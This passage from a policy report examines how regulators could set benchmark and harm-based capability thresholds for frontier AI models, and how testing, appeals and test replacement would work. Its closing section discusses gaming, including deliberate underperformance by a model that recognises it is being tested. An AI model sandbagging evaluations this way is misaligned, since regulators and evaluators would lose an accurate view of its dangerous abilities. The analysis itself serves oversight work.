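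METR leaves the cut-off scores blank but wants those for the danger-related tests to be well below the level of human experts and of leading models from 2024. On ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%. Low cut-offs make the screen less likely to miss a dangerous model, but they produce more false alarms, and so does a longer list of tests. If ten independent tests each had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, 40% of harmless models would fail the screen. A model that had memorised HumanEval could also be wrongly flagged, and it would then have to go through a round of testing.

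The savings can still be large. Suppose the screen costs $5,000 per model and the full tests cost $500,000, both invented figures. Testing 100 models in full would cost $50 million. If the screen flagged 20 of them and only those 20 went on to the full tests, the total would be $10.5 million.

Vanschoren, one of the researchers behind the EU's principal-components proposal, suggests a similar procedure in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025). Every general-purpose model would get a set of cheap capability tests, plus quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models would go on to tests of specific dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, if they scored above a minimum or were intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis. The final classification would combine general capability with evidence of harmful behaviour.

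Vanschoren argues that safety tests can identify risky models that are not among the most capable, but the screen would exempt many of those models before they took most of the tests. For example, it could exempt a mid-ranking model with unusual hacking skill. METR's template reduces this problem by including cheap hacking and biology tests in the screen. Vanschoren's screen also relies on tests for manipulation and loss of control, and the study describes testing in both areas as being at an early stage.

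### Indicators tied to a particular harm

A general index gives no reason to set the threshold at 160 instead of 150. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose starting from the harm that a model could cause. For each type of attack, they calculate

expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of causing $1 million in damage, the expected harm is $20 million. If AI raises the chance to 5%, the harm rises to $50 million, of which AI accounts for $30 million.

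The researchers then look for a test that can stand in for P. The best models should still score differently on it, and it should have independent confirmation and resemble the real attack. For hacking, they choose a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. They also adjust the expected harm for how widely the developer releases the model, since criminals need access to a model to misuse it.

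In the researchers' central calculation, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to global cybercrime damage of about $500 billion. Keeping the added damage below $1 billion would require safeguards that cut effective access to about 1.5% of public access. The researchers chose many of the inputs themselves, and the $500 billion could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also ignore how AI helps defenders. If defenders used AI to cancel out all the added harm from phishing and other common attacks, about $18 billion would remain, which is still far above $1 billion but also depends on the researchers' own estimates.

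The proposed threshold would require stronger safeguards once a model completed the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, in a fixed number of trials with 100 million tokens each. It does not depend on these dollar figures. In ten trials, Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded, GPT-5.5 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview succeeded six times. A shared rule would have covered both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. In April 2026, OpenAI applied its own cybersecurity threshold to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's policy had no such threshold to apply to Mythos Preview.

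The margin in this rule does not work as intended. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a standard confidence interval (Clopper-Pearson) to be above zero, so that one lucky run cannot decide the result. But the lower end is above zero after any success, so a single success would trigger the rule. In ten trials, one success gives a lower end of 0.25%, and two give 2.5%. Requiring a lower end above 5% would create a real margin, because a model would then need three successes in ten. That would exclude GPT-5.5 and include Mythos Preview. Ten trials can also miss a capable model, since one that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten.

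The method produced no usable threshold for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole process of making and using a weapon, still distinguishes between the best models, and has been independently confirmed. Biological attacks are also so rare that there are few records to check the estimates against.

For automated AI research, they replace the harm calculation with the speed of progress on the ECI. A developer would cross the threshold if its models improved at least five times as fast as the earlier trend over at least three months. Reading scores from Anthropic's chart, they calculate that Mythos Preview was 16 points above a model released 134 days earlier, a rate of 43.6 points a year. That is 2.66 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year, so Anthropic did not cross the threshold.

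Anterola and colleagues chose a factor of five to accommodate all three leading companies' frameworks. Five times the normal rate for three months yields one extra year of progress, as does twice the normal rate for a year. But a developer that stayed at twice the normal rate would meet Anthropic's condition on speed without ever reaching a factor of five. Developers could also avoid the threshold by delaying a release. A gain of 21 points in three months would cross it, but releasing the same model after six months would halve the ratio to about 2.6. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that outside auditors may need to see models before release.

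A regulator could also use an index limited to one kind of danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks using the ECI method. An index like this depends less on any single test than the simulated attack does, and it relates more closely to the harm than a general score does. But most of the benchmarks measured how well a model builds an attack on a known weakness, and an attacker also has to find the weakness. Anterola and colleagues cite the analysis as showing that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building attacks, but that its lead in finding weaknesses was less clear.

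### Requiring breadth and stability together

A test on a single day can make a temporary ability look lasting. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) therefore proposes thresholds for both the breadth and the stability of a model's abilities. Breadth is a weighted average over ten abilities, with weights based partly on research into human intelligence. Reasoning counts for 14% and processing speed for 6%. Stability is the cube root of the product of three scores between 0 and 1, which measure whether the model keeps the same strengths and weaknesses when conditions change, remembers what it learned days earlier, and corrects its mistakes over repeated attempts.

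| Tier | Breadth | Stability | Further condition | Consequences include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Above 60% | Above 0.75 | None | Quarterly assessments |
| B | Above 75% | Above 0.85 | Memory score above 0.7 after three days | Independent safety audits |
| C | Above 90% | Above 0.9 | All three stability scores above levels based on human performance | Limits on deployment |

Reynolds calls these numbers illustrative. Because the formula multiplies the three stability scores, one weakness can keep a model out of every tier. Even with perfect scores on the other two, a model needs a memory score above 0.42 to reach Tier A. Reynolds notes that many current models cannot retain new information between sessions, so they would not be regulated, however broad their abilities. Excluding them may be reasonable in a definition of general intelligence, which is Reynolds's subject, but a model can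 help write malware without this kind of memory.

Reynolds would announce the kinds of changes in conditions in advance but choose the specific ones at random, to discourage training for the test. The evaluators would publish the random seeds afterwards so others could check the draw. This protects against developers who want high scores, but a developer that wanted to avoid Tier A would only have to do badly on one of the tier's two conditions.

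Ordinary errors have a similar effect. Suppose a model truly exceeds two thresholds, but each test has an independent 15% chance of scoring it below the threshold. A rule that requires both results would cover the model 72% of the time, while a rule that requires either would cover it 98% of the time. Requiring every result works better when passing brings a benefit, such as permission to use a model in hospitals, because the developer then has a reason to do well on every test.

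### A profile instead of one number

The AI Capability Indicators from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rate AI systems on nine separate scales, including language, problem solving and vision, with five levels each. An official can see from these scales that a system is strong in language but weak in vision, which an average would hide. A law on driverless vehicles could refer to the vision scale and ignore the language scale.

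Nine scales with five levels allow almost two million different profiles, so a law would still need a rule for deciding which ones count. Covering any system that reached level 4 on any scale would catch narrow systems, and averaging the levels would turn the profile back into an index. A small error has no effect in the middle of a level, but near a boundary it can move a system up or down a whole level. The scales also describe broad human abilities, and none is specific to hacking or biological weapons, so they are more useful for explaining a system's abilities to officials than for triggering safety duties.

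### Rules for running the tests

A law that used any of these designs would need to specify a version of the test and keep each model's result until someone tested the model again. For an index based on item response theory, the regulator could freeze the difficulty and slope of every benchmark and estimate only the new model's capability, so adding that model would not change the other models' scores. In the example above, Mythos 5 would have kept its June status.

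The frozen version of a test has to include the hardware. In one of Anthropic's research tasks, a model has to make a small language model train faster. Anthropic discovered that earlier runs had used several types of processor, and repeated them on a fixed configuration. Claude Opus 4.7's speed-up rose from 34.8 times to 50.7 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose by 59%, while Opus 4.5's hardly changed. A hypothetical threshold of 40 times would have missed Opus 4.7 on the original hardware but covered it on the fixed configuration.

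Independent evaluators need access to the model without the safeguards that block dangerous requests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how these safeguards interfered with outside tests. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the index's tasks in its place. Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions, was not publicly available, so outsiders could not test it independently. A score that includes refusals and replacement answers measures what the public can use, but a capability threshold needs a score for the underlying model.

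Evaluators also need to try hard to bring out the model's abilities. In the repeated runs of Anthropic's training test, Opus 4.8 achieved a speed-up of only 32.6 times, well below that of its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Its records showed that it usually stopped after one round of further improvements, although its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's. A regulator that relied on the average would have underestimated what a persistent user could get from the model.

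Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for developers to train for them, but a company must still be able to appeal. The regulator could prepare two secret sets of questions of similar difficulty and have a different evaluator use the second set for appeals. It could then retire the first set and let the company's experts inspect it. Publishing the random seeds, as Reynolds suggests, would show that nobody had picked the questions to produce a particular result.

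The appeal should use the average of the two results instead of the more favourable one. If a model's true score is one standard error above the threshold, it has a 16% chance of scoring below the threshold on a single test. That chance would rise to 29% if the company could keep the lower of two independent results. With the average it would fall to 8%, because independent errors partly cancel out.

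Regulators need to replace a test before scores saturate and it stops separating models. They could give the same models both the old and the new test to find the new score that matches the old threshold. If the old threshold is 60% and models that score 60% on the old test typically score 35% on the new one, the new threshold would be 35%. Vanschoren suggests that a group of experts from several fields review the tests continuously, with updates every six months. METR's template requires a public record of every change, which would help companies and courts establish which rule applied on a given date.

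### A stable rule or a current one

Replacing the tests frequently keeps them informative but can gradually change what the threshold means. Suppose each replacement shifts the scale by about 1 point in a random direction. After eight replacements, one every six months for four years, the scale would typically have shifted by √8, or about 2.8 points. A model could then need noticeably more or less ability to cross a threshold still set at 160.

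Leaving the tests unchanged would avoid the drift, but once the leading models neared the maximum score, their scores would be too close to distinguish them. That would matter less for a threshold that marks a fixed danger, such as the ability to complete a particular cyberattack, than for one meant to identify the most advanced models.

Very frequent updates would also respond to changes smaller than the measurement error. At the recent rate of about 13 ECI points a year, the leading models gain about 6.5 points in six months and about 3 in three months. The lower end of Mythos 5.1's interval is almost 4 points below its score, so a quarterly change in the threshold would often be smaller than the error. Updating every six months is therefore reasonable for a rule that follows the frontier. Companies would also need notice of each change. METR's template requires approval at least two weeks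 before a change takes effect, which may be enough for one company's own policy but not for a law that applies to its competitors too.

### Whether developers would game any measure

Critics of score-based rules can cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded or punished for it. If a threshold were published, developers would know which scores to avoid, and they could make a model deliberately underperform on the test, train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or delay a release. Better test questions would not prevent all of these responses.

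The best way to use scores despite their errors is to combine them with measures that fail in different ways. A small model trained to imitate a large one may stay below a compute threshold but still score highly on a benchmark. A large model that deliberately underperforms on the benchmark still took a large amount of compute to train. A specialised biology tool may stay below both the compute and benchmark thresholds, but a direct test of its biological abilities could identify it. If any one of these measures is enough to trigger an investigation, a developer trying to avoid one has to evade them all, which takes more work and leaves more evidence.

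Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of evading each of three measures. If the chances were independent, it would evade all three only 2.7% of the time. In practice they are not independent, because a model that recognises tests could deliberately underperform on both the general benchmarks and the direct tests. If evading one of these always meant evading the other, the chance of evading all three would rise to 9%. Training compute does not have this weakness, because regulators can check it from company records without testing the model.

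More triggers also mean more false alarms. If each of three measures wrongly flagged 10% of harmless models, and the errors were independent, the combination would flag about 27% of them. A regulator could accept that rate when a flag leads only to further testing, but should require direct evidence of a dangerous ability, such as a completed cyberattack in a simulation, before restricting a model's release. Developers who wanted to avoid restrictions would then concentrate on defeating the direct tests, so those tests most need independent evaluators with full access to the model.
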